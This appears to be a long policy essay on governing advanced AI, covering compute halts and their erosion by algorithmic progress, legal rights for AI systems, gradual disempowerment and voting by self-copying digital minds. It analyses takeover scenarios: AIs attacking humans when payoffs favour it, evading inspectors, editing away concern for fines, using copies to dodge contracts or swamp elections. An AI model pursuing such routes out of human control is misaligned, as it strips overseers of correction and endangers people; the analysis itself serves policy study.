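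They disagree with Plan A mainly about whether AI can be trusted to help solve alignment. Early systems may not be clever enough to help, and those that are may be too dangerous to build. Plan A's supporters answer that a long halt would probably collapse before alignment was solved. But if Plan A collapsed before then, the result would be worse, because the race would restart with AI at the level of the best human experts and far more chips in the world. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's contributors said that the full shutdown it calls "Plan S" might even be better than Plan A.

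### When fewer chips are enough

Both the halt and Plan A rely on AI needing huge numbers of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²², the threshold for monitoring, in a little over four years.

Sixteen H100 chips are the most that anyone could keep unmonitored. At half their rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only two weeks to perform 10²². Four years of ordinary progress would therefore let a small group secretly train, in two weeks, a model as capable as the strongest that the agreement allows today.

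Plan A has the same weakness. At that rate of progress, the 1.5% of its chips that China had hidden could do as much within four years as its whole stock could at the start. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered roughly two years' worth of improvement at once.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research as well as large training runs. They think governments could enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If the ban slowed yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.3, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take more than 17 years instead of four.

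Plan A is also meant to slow algorithmic progress, but it keeps research public so that outsiders can check it. In the forum discussion, one reader wanted governments to restrict publication instead, as the US did with military radar. Another pointed out that if American and Chinese officials shared a secret and very efficient algorithm, each government could run it on computers hidden from the other. A third noticed that most progress under Plan A comes from building more chips, so a sudden algorithmic discovery could be run on far more hardware than it could today.

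A new kind of processor, made by a different method, might come from a factory that nobody was monitoring. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition extend its research ban to other approaches to AI, but the coalition would first have to recognise those approaches.

The training limits would not apply to an upload, because its maker would copy a brain instead of training a model. The limit on unmonitored chips might still apply if the upload needed more than 16 of them.

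Limits on training also don't stop a dangerous model that already exists. Running a model takes far less computation than training it, so copies could run on small groups of chips. Controlling them would require monitoring how people use computers as well as how they train models, which Scher and colleagues consider much more invasive. They want the halt to begin before AI can do a substantial part of AI research, because such a model could look for more efficient algorithms itself. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's AI research.

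## Contract and property rights for AI systems

Some developers might evade a halt, and a capability limit might come too late. People could then live alongside a successor whose goals differ from theirs and which they cannot reliably switch off. Some economists and lawyers think a shared legal system could still protect people. If the successor could own property, make contracts and sue, it could get much of what it wanted by trade and would have less reason to use force.

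### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson, who doubted Tegmark's account of fast self-improvement, thinks people should worry more about sharing a good law with machines and less about giving them the right values. He compares this to emigration, where people look for a country where their skills earn money, the shops sell what they want and thieves are rare. They don't usually study how its residents answer surveys about their values.

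As long as machines are about as able as people, Hanson wants them to be capable, peaceful trading partners. Once machines are vastly more able, people would have little work to sell. Like pensioners choosing where to retire, they would mainly need neighbours who respected their savings.

Obedience to law is also easier to check than values. An inspector can find out whether a factory dumped waste in a river, but not whether its owners care about the river. A rule about conduct still applies after a successor has edited its goals. But a much cleverer successor could find harmful things to do that the rule's drafters had not thought to forbid, and someone has to be able to enforce the rule.

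### A society of uploads

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by uploads, which he calls ems (short for emulations). According to his summary for MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans and would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Many would be "spurs", copies that last a few hours before they end or retire. Because employers could easily copy workers, wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running an em. All humans would soon have to retire, but collectively they would be rich.

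Hanson expects ems to leave this wealth alone for much the same reasons that workers today don't rob pensioners. Robbery on that scale would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on, and many workers have ties to the people they would be robbing. Ems would also eventually retire to slower speeds, and would then be as vulnerable as humans.

This protection might not last. Hanson thinks the em era could end after a year or two, and he doesn't know what would follow. Even to last two years, the law protecting human savings would have to survive what ems, at their usual speed, would experience as 2,000 years.

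Collective wealth would not help a person who owned nothing. A basic income might, but Hanson pointed out in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* that the government paying it would need access to the assets that stayed valuable once AI did most jobs. If brain emulations crowded into a few dense cities, as he expects, most national governments would have few of those assets to tax.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, predicted on Econlib (2016) that most ems would in effect be slaves. He expected that most people would not see them as human, and that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the conditions in which the copies woke up. His prediction undercuts the comparison with pensioners, because an em that can't own anything has no savings to protect and little reason to defend a law that protects other people's savings.

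Spurs might have even less reason to support the law. Hanson doesn't expect them to resist being ended, but Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* objects that each would be a fully aware copy of a human mind. The review adds that a spur with only enough computing time for its task would have little chance to plan a revolt.

### Why both sides might attack

Ems would at least start with human feelings. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider AI systems that might have none. They accept that banning such systems might be wise, if feasible, and ask what the law could do if someone built them anyway.

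Their model has two players, humans and AIs, and treats each as a single decision-maker. The AIs have some goals that people don't want, and they can anticipate what people will do. They are moderately powerful, so humans can't reliably control them but could still hurt them in a fight. Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. Any time it spends on its own goals is a waste to the owner, who may delete or retrain it. The system can foresee this, and also that the police and perhaps the army would back the owner.

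Each side can either attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore the humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threats of punishment don't help, because the AIs already expect deletion.

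A legal right against deletion and retraining helps only under certain payoffs. Salib and Goldstein assume that humans would still make the AIs work for them, but would treat them well enough that the AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs would then do better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and humans would do better than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is too little to share for the AIs to get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Humans would also gain by withdrawing the right later, so the AIs would have little reason to trust it.

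### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue over harm, which could make both humans and AIs richer. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Without enforceable contracts, such a deal is another prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each party gets 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, cheating brings only 2, so both parties do better by keeping the deal.

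A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner would face no court afterwards. But courts can enforce small contracts, and the parties can keep making them. One trade earns each side only 3, but after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would have earned.

War remains possible, because attacking is still the best reply to an attack. Let *V* be the total value of trade to each side, and let *p* be the probability that the other side will trade peacefully. Trading is then worth *pV*, and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is the better choice only if

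*p* > 1,000/(*V* − 4,000)

| Trades expected | Value to each side | How likely the other side must be to trade peacefully |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

At 1,667 trades, each side would need to be almost certain of the other's intentions. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more than that. They also want governments to grant AIs contract and property rights early, while AIs are still weak and humans could exploit them, because giving up that advantage would show that humans meant to cooperate.

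Their calculation ignores discounting, or giving less weight to later gains. They say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only up to a point. If each trade counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a week, a side that discounted the future by more than about 3% a year would never reach 5,000. A risk that the partnership will end has the same effect. An AI that expected people to repeal its rights within a decade might therefore prefer to attack, unless the trades were much larger or more frequent.

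Evidence from human conflicts gives some support to the idea that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners.

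### The rights that AIs would not get

The proposal gives AIs no right to improve themselves, because a sudden gain in power could make an attack worthwhile. It also gives them no right to reproduce, because copying is so easy that they could soon outnumber people. They would have no general right to privacy, since they could use it to hide new abilities. Salib and Goldstein take no firm view on whether AIs should have the right to vote.

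AIs would also have duties. They might have to record how they used computing power, give regulators copies of their weights, and stay out of weapons and politics. Once an AI owned property, courts could fine it for breaching these duties. The fines would depend on how much the breach helped the AI become uncontrollable, since it might not yet have harmed anyone.

To enforce these limits, inspectors would need to know where the AIs were running, how many copies existed and what they could do. Enforcing a capability limit would require much the same inspections. Legal rights therefore can't replace human control altogether, because an AI that evaded the inspectors would keep the benefits of property without the restrictions.

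Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI might use its wealth to become strong enough to attack safely. They still think rights would usually reduce the danger, since in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights attacks anyway. That conclusion depends on the payoffs they chose. If owners could have kept such a system under control for another ten years, letting it hold wealth might only have helped it escape sooner.

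### Whether humans would have anything to sell

Trade keeps peace between humans and AIs only while humans have something that AIs want. At first, humans would own nearly all the computers, land and power stations, but they could sell each of these only once. After that, they would have to sell their labor.

Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even if AIs were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, because the chips that would control its repair robots could be finding primes instead.

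The argument depends on which resource the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips, so an AI that needed more chips could hire people and pay them in medicine or energy. But if the AI were short of energy, keeping workers alive would use up energy it wanted to save. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would do best to seize the power supply and let humans starve. They hope that a powerful AI would build fusion reactors and end the shortage. But a successor that could also make its own hardware could keep adding chips until energy was scarce again.

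Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. An AI won't pay a person more than it would cost to get the job done another way. If a robot can maintain a server for $5 a day, including the value of the chips it ties up, no human will earn more than $5 a day for the job, even if food costs more than that. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but farmers stopped keeping them when the work no longer paid for their feed.

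Human work might also hold its value because, when machines make some goods very cheap, a larger share of spending can go to whatever still needs slow human labour. Salib and Goldstein note that as farming and manufacturing became more efficient in the twentieth century, their shares of the economy shrank. This effect could support human wages for a long time, provided machines stayed worse than humans at some jobs or customers wanted a human to do them.

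### Whether a stronger party would keep to the law

Even a strong AI might prefer a settlement to a war that destroyed things it wanted. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that.

By the same arithmetic, humans can expect less as the AI gets stronger. With a 95% chance of winning, the AI could expect 76% from a war and humans 4%. Both sides would still gain from peace, but the AI could insist on a division that left humans with little more than 4%. Courts and contracts might survive, but on terms that kept getting worse for humans.

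Humans could try to ensure that AIs would lose a lot by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people. The system would not threaten a successor that had moved to another kind of hardware.

A state may seize property even when it would profit from respecting it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants from Jewish families that had converted to Christianity. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal, because they could not collect a debt once the Inquisition had jailed the debtor. The Inquisition robbed the converted families even though Hanson's argument about pensioners applied to them too, since robbing them damaged a financial system on which the whole country relied.

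### Contracts with minds that edit and copy themselves

A contract continues to bind a party whose goals change. A company that replaces its directors and changes its business still owes its debts, and the law could likewise hold a successor to its contracts after it edits its goals. But a fine would not deter a successor that no longer cared about money. A successor might even edit out its concern for money so that nobody could threaten it with fines.

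Copying is harder for the law to handle. An AI could take payment for a year's work, copy itself, give the money to the copy and delete the original. The customer would then have a claim against a party that no longer existed. Courts already deal with similar tricks involving shell companies, and they could make all copies liable for one another's debts. But a copy might then owe money because of another copy that it had split from years earlier and could not control. Requiring the AI to put down a deposit would be simpler, though it would protect the customer only up to the size of the deposit.

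Salib and Goldstein argue that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best treated as one party. This is reasonable when the copies are first made. But once they have edited themselves in different ways, a bargain with one no longer binds the others, and a single copy that prefers to attack could start a war. Copies that disagreed would also need a way to settle their disputes, which would give them a reason to maintain a legal system, as Hanson hopes.

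### Losing influence without a war

People could also lose control even if every AI system obeyed the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people mainly because they can't run without them. Votes and consumer choices also help keep these systems serving people, but they would have less influence once AI could do the work.

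The economy might change first. When Kulveit and colleagues were writing, workers had received about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending made up around 70% of output. Firms sold mostly to people, who had money largely because firms needed their work. If AI did that work better and more cheaply, firms that kept human staff would lose business to firms that didn't. Employers and students would expect this and spend less on training, which would make people even less useful to firms. Income would then go to the owners of AI, or to AI systems themselves, and firms would produce for those buyers.

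People might keep getting richer while their share of wealth falls. Suppose they start with 99% of all wealth and AI systems with 1%, and that human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 20%. After 34 years people would be five times as rich and would own about half of all wealth. After 69 years they would be 29 times as rich and would own about 1%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities.

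Culture has depended on people too. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can write, recommend and pass on material among themselves, a belief could spread even while it harmed every person who held it. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies could take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

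States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies could become less responsive too. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a ruler can order, but automated forces might not refuse. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft and interpret laws.

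People might try to use one of these institutions to repair another. If AI took their jobs, for example, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But people who once funded the state would then depend on it for money, just as it stopped needing their work. AI companies could also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

None of this requires an AI system to seek power. A company that automates its accounts and a lonely person who befriends a chatbot may both get what they wanted.

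### Whether people could keep their influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting how far AI systems can own assets or take part in markets, which is nearly the opposite of what Salib and Goldstein recommend. The choice depends partly on what an AI would do without property. Property gives an AI that would otherwise fight a reason not to, but if the AI would have remained a tool, property lets it accumulate wealth that would otherwise have belonged to people.

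People could also try to keep ownership of the AI systems and live on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that owning capital doesn't preserve power when an economy is growing fast. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many stayed rich for generations, so the example suggests that owners might have a long and comfortable decline, though this wouldn't help people who own no capital.

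Another suggestion is to give people AI delegates that represent their interests and keep up with faster competitors. A loyal delegate might warn its user about a harmful trend and help people act together against it. But the warning wouldn't remove the pressure to automate, because a country that kept people in charge could still fall behind one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment, and they expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps.

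In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the comparison with oil states and recommend AI that makes ordinary people more productive instead of replacing them. Norway is encouraging because it has remained a democracy despite its large oil income. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, so the comparison favours strengthening institutions before AI does most of the work.

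*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part of the argument as a flowchart in which widespread AI displaces workers until they can't afford to live. It classes this kind of risk as unintentional and spread across many agents, with no single defining event. A safety test of one model would therefore probably miss it. Much of the paper's remedy involves changing how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

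*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption may be wrong, because AI companies depend on paying customers, working power grids and stable governments. Mass unemployment could disrupt all of these and slow AI development before machines were able to run an economy alone. However, once AI systems could build, supply and repair their own factories, human poverty would no longer slow them down.

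## Votes for minds that can copy and edit themselves

Contract and property rights would let AI systems trade under laws they had no part in making. Giving them a vote would affect human control more, because a legislature can repeal every other safeguard, including limits on copying and capabilities.

Excluding such minds could also be unjust. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI, Emma, whose mind is much like an adult human's. Emma can't vote, own property or choose to sign a contract. Her maker also stops her from developing political opinions, because any opinion might annoy some of its customers.

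### Who belongs to a people

Every democracy has a law about who may vote, but that law needs a better justification than the approval of existing voters. Otherwise, an all-male electorate could exclude women and call the result democratic. Political philosophers mostly rely on two principles.

Under the all-affected principle, people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken seriously, this would give everyone in the world a say in almost everything. The principle could also cover many things besides people, depending on what counts as an interest. A virus and a chess program, for example, both have something like a goal, which a law can help or hinder.

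Philosophers can avoid giving viruses the vote by counting only the interests of conscious beings. A digital mind that could suffer would then qualify, but so would dogs and newborn babies. Philosophers could instead count only the interest in living a life of one's own choosing. A digital mind that formed and revised its own plans would then qualify, but this criterion would also suggest that the interests of small children need not count in politics.

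Under the all-subjected principle, anyone who must obey the law should have a say in making it. If this means anyone with legal duties, lawmakers could exclude digital minds by declining to recognise them as legal persons, although non-humans can be recognised, as a river has been in New Zealand. A stricter version covers only those who can obey a law because they accept its authority. Refraining from murder involves accepting a rule, while avoiding a cliff edge does not. The AIs in Salib and Goldstein's model keep the peace when it benefits them, which is more like avoiding the cliff edge.

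Voters also have to understand a choice and form a judgement about it. Babies can't, so the state protects them without giving them a vote. A digital mind that could suffer but not follow an argument would be in much the same position. A mind that reasons well about justice but feels nothing is a harder case. If people need votes to protect their own welfare, such a mind may not need one, because it may have no welfare.

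Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that an AI without feelings could still be an equal citizen. They follow the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that citizens need two "moral powers": a sense of justice, which lets them cooperate on fair terms, and the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. They think that neither power requires feelings, but that current AI systems lack both, partly because their behaviour is too inconsistent.

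They also object to making citizenship depend on a test for sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. There is no agreed way to measure sentience, and humans couldn't prove their own. If citizenship were graded by sentience, a person who felt unusually little pleasure would rank below everyone else.

This is a good reason not to grade citizens by their inner lives. But the alternative is to judge a mind by its behaviour, and companies already train models to talk sensibly about justice. A successor that could edit itself might meet the standard when it applied for citizenship and drop its sense of justice a week later. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar require the moral powers to be stable, but a mind with free access to its own code would find that hard to demonstrate.

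### Why digital minds might have stronger claims than people

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that some digital minds could have stronger moral claims than humans. They start from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gets so much happiness from what it consumes that a strict utilitarian would have to give it everything. They prefer the politer term "super-beneficiary" for a mind that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human. They also discuss the more controversial idea of "super-patients", minds whose higher moral status would make their interests count for more.

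Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries because they may need few resources. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. They might also enjoy life more. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. People designing digital minds would not have to copy that imbalance. And if well-being means getting what one wants, a mind whose only desire was for at least fourteen stars to exist would be satisfied without being given any resources.

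Shulman and Bostrom also count rapid reproduction as a route to super-beneficiary status. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that this confuses individuals with groups, since no single mind among a million ordinary ones is a super-beneficiary. The distinction matters for voting because elections count voters regardless of how much each has at stake. A million ordinary minds would therefore have a million times as many votes as a single blissful one.

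Rawls's account gives humans some protection because it counts everyone who has the moral powers to a basic degree as an equal citizen. A successor much wiser than any human would get no extra votes for its wisdom. But equal votes would not protect humans if successors outnumbered them.

The same problem affects welfare payments. If the state divided a fixed budget equally among all residents and digital minds multiplied, each share would eventually fall below what a human needs to live. Shulman and Bostrom look for a compromise by comparing three ways to divide all resources:

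- Humans get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

The third option is almost as good as the second for someone who wants the most well-being overall. It could also be very good for humans, because digital minds might make the economy far larger. If the economy grew a millionfold, humans' 0.01% share would be a hundred times today's entire output. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that a case could be made for humanity controlling a larger share, about 10%.

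The hard part is making the bargain last when humans are a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to preserve it and who design later minds to want the same. They note that people already support some expensive minorities, including the elderly and the British royal family. Humans might live very well under this arrangement, but they wouldn't be in control. If the majority edited away its affection for humans, humans would have too few votes to reverse the change.

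### One mind, 33 doublings

If a mind copies itself and every copy does the same, the number of minds doubles each time. After 33 doublings there are 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people on Earth. Reaching that number would take 22 years if the minds doubled every eight months, and a little over two years if they doubled every 25 days.

Most of the growth comes at the end. After 30 doublings, the copies would make up only about 12% of a combined population of humans and copies, but three doublings later they would be the majority. At the faster rate, a parliament that waited for the 12% mark before acting would have 75 days before the copies outnumbered humans.

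Far fewer copies could decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. A single mind could exceed that margin by doubling ten times, which would make 1,024 voters.

Copies need computers to run on, so an election with unlimited copying would favour whoever could pay for the most hardware. The copies would need to exist only long enough to vote. Suppose that running each one costs $3 an hour. For $3,000, a mind could split into a thousand copies, have each vote within the hour, and merge them back into a single mind, which alone would live under the government the thousand had chosen. That is $3 a vote, compared with roughly $100 a voter spent on the 2024 US federal elections.

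The law could require a copy to exist separately for a year before voting. At the same running cost, each vote would then cost about $26,000. This would deter most people, but the copies could work during the year to earn their running costs.

Editing could undermine the secret ballot, which discourages vote buying because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. A digital mind could let a buyer inspect its intentions. It could also save a backup, let the buyer install a sincere enthusiasm for one candidate, vote, and restore the backup the next morning. An employer that controlled its workers' code could make the same edit to all of them without paying. Elections are supposed to let voters' opinions shape the government, but people who wanted to govern could use such edits to choose those opinions themselves.

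Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved version of a mind could review later changes and veto them after seeing their effects. This review would catch many edits made by force or by mistake, but not an edit that the earlier version had agreed to sell. A ban on editing before an election would have to distinguish editing from ordinary learning. It would also burden some voters far more than others, since a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would experience a one-month ban as 83 years.

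Even a mind's choice of hardware could affect an election result. Many countries elect representatives by district, and a mind could move to a data centre in a closely fought district much more easily than a family can move house.

### Ways to limit the power of copies

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. The table applies five possible remedies to the mind that doubled 33 times.

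| Remedy | Political power of the 8.6 billion copies | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying | One vote for each copy the limit allows | The state would restrict reproduction and inspect private computers |
| One vote shared by all copies | One vote in total | Copies that have become different people have almost no say |
| Separate chambers | Control of one chamber | The two chambers can block each other |
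| Human veto | A majority, except on protected subjects | A tiny minority can block fair reforms |
| Protection without a vote | None | Their rights depend on the goodwill of those who vote |

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on copying by asking what people would do if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect the law would soon limit births, perhaps with quotas or by making parents put up enough money to support each child. If such a rule would be fair to humans, a similar one could be fair to digital minds.

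Enforcing limits on copying would require authorities to know what was running on any computer that could hold a mind. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital inspectors could search private machines, report only crimes and erase their memories of everything else. They would also allow limits on the political power of illegal copies, so that nobody gained by making them. But this would penalise a copy for something its maker did, much as laws once penalised children for being born outside marriage.

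**A shared vote.** Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that a mind might have to share its vote with any copies it makes. After one copy, each would have half a vote, and after 33 doublings, each would have less than an eight-billionth. If copies merged, their fractions would be added. This is the neatest answer to the counting problem because the total would stay the same however often a mind split and merged. Nobody would gain votes by copying, so there would be no need to stop minds from copying themselves.

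Making copies share one vote becomes less fair as time passes. Two copies that had lived apart for 20 years might disagree about everything, and their half-votes would cancel out. Identical twins come from one embryo, yet each has a full vote. The state would also need rules about what counts as a copy. A company could change a copy slightly and register it as a new person with a full vote. If the law instead treated every mind developed from the same base model as a copy, millions of quite different minds might have to share one vote. If unrelated minds could merge and keep all their votes, a rich mind could buy power by absorbing poor ones.

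Humans and digital minds could each elect a chamber, with laws needing a majority in both. Some divided countries have used similar rules. Belgium requires certain laws to win majorities among both its Dutch-speaking and its French-speaking members of parliament. Cyprus adopted separate majorities for tax laws in 1960, and disputes over them helped to bring down its power-sharing government at the end of 1963. Under a two-chamber system, digital minds could still gain votes in their own chamber's elections by copying themselves. The system would also need a rule for when someone who replaced their brain piece by piece should start voting for the digital chamber.

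Humans could give up their majority but keep a veto over a few subjects, such as their own property and the rules on copying. The veto would work only if the majority respected it. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement between parties who don't trust each other. They suggest that the less clever party should design the bot and the cleverer one inspect it, because the cleverer party might hide a flaw in a bot it designed. This fails if the less clever party can't build a capable enough bot, which might well be true of humans.

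**Protection without a vote.** *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sees a case for giving digital people rights against interference, and considers some that humans have never needed. One would let a digital person leave certain conditions permanently, so that nobody could reload a saved copy that had objected to being reloaded. The paper also warns that some rights could give digital people more legitimate power and so make an AI takeover easier. Withholding the vote reduces that danger. But people without votes have often been the first to lose their other rights, and Emma would still live under rules she had no part in making.

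Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the possibility of two political communities, related somewhat as nations are, and ask whether a human could choose to live under the other community's constitution. Each community could then count votes in its own way. But the border would protect humans only while their neighbours respected it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a society with access to resources in space could quickly grow far larger than a society without such access, and leave it powerless.

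Some critics doubt that human institutions can be adapted this far. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's proposals as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they were updating a declaration of human rights for beings that don't fit its categories. This criticism applies more strongly to voting than to most other rights, because an election can't produce a result until somebody counts the minds in a computer, while a ban on torture makes sense without that count.

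### Minds that want freedom and minds that want to serve

People could have ordinary reasons to create digital minds that want independence. Someone might find an artificial friend unconvincing if it never minded being switched off. A person who uploaded their own mind, or paid for a copy of a dead parent, would probably expect the digital version to still want to run its own life. Such minds might ask for wages and later for votes, and people who thought of them as friends or relatives might support them.

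Humans could then lose political control through decisions they made freely and for decent reasons. This could happen even if the new voters had ordinary values. Many people already think that scarce resources should go where they do the most good. Digital minds that agreed might decide to spend the money needed to house and feed one human on a hundred minds like themselves.

This is a plausible way to lose control, and a test for hostile goals would miss it. But it requires the mistake of giving full votes to minds that can multiply without limit. A country could recognise uploaded parents as citizens and still make each parent's copies share one vote. The new citizens might also value things other than efficiency, as people do when they look after their grandparents.

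Developers could try to avoid the conflict by building minds that are happy to serve and don't want rights. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that this would be wrong if the minds had human-like moral status, because such minds should be able to see their own interests as equal to anyone else's. Few people would accept a scheme to breed humans who enjoyed being slaves.

Shulman and Bostrom are more willing to shape what digital minds want. A child will develop some character without genetic engineering, but a programmer has to give a digital mind some set of preferences, and might as well choose those with good results. A digital mind might also avoid the conflict that an engineered child could have between buried desires and engineered ones, especially if its makers added only a mild wish to respect human interests and otherwise left it free.

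That is a reasonable defence of building minds that are considerate to humans, but it is much less convincing for minds that want nothing for themselves. Even Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent offers little protection when a designer has engineered it, and that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass if employers wanted such workers.

Willing servants would be dangerous voters too, because a company that owned a million of them would in effect have a million votes. Denying them the vote would prevent this, but then the only digital voters would be the ones that wanted independence. Servants that could edit themselves also might not stay willing to serve. In theory, a perfectly rational agent that foresaw the effects of each edit would keep its wish to serve, but real systems aren't perfectly rational.

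### What the public would grant

Most people don't currently favour political rights for AI, even when asked to assume that it has feelings. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Subsets of each group imagined an AI system that they were confident had subjective experience, and said what rights it should have.

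| | Public who agreed | AI researchers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability for its actions | 77% | 74% |
| Legal protection from harm | 48% | 57% |
| "Computing rights", such as energy and updates | 49% | 35% |
| Some civil and political rights | 36% | 29% |
| Freedom from others' control | 33% | 29% |

Nearly half of each group opposed civil and political rights. Support for the vote itself may be lower than the table suggests, because the question also covered freedom of expression and citizenship. Comparing these results with the top row shows that many people would hold an AI that can feel accountable for its actions but give it no say in the rules, which the all-subjected principle forbids.

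Other surveys also find substantial minorities in favour of some rights. Anthis and Ladak (2024) report that 38% of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI in 2023, while 63% wanted to ban AI smarter than humans. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) covers 353 people who had turned to AI for emotional support and might be expected to sympathise with it. Of these, 38% thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, but only 8% thought AIs should eventually have rights similar to humans'.

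Opinion could change once people met a mind like Emma. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to forecast public attitudes ten years after the creation of the first digital mind. The median forecast was that half of citizens would support basic protection from harm and 30% would support civil rights beyond that. The experts disagreed widely, and about a quarter of those surveyed skipped these questions.

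If the 30% figure is roughly right, humans are unlikely to vote themselves out of power within that decade. But a later majority could do so in a single election. This would be very hard to undo, because once copies had full votes and outnumbered humans, taking those votes away would require the copies' consent. Any rule about how to count copies would therefore have to be in place before the first digital mind voted.

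## Legal personhood and public office for machines

No country lets machines vote, but several governments have had to decide whether a machine can be a legal person or hold public office. These cases are good evidence of how lawmakers react to the idea, but none involved an entity that could redesign itself, so they are much weaker evidence of whether the law could govern a successor.

### Useful or owed

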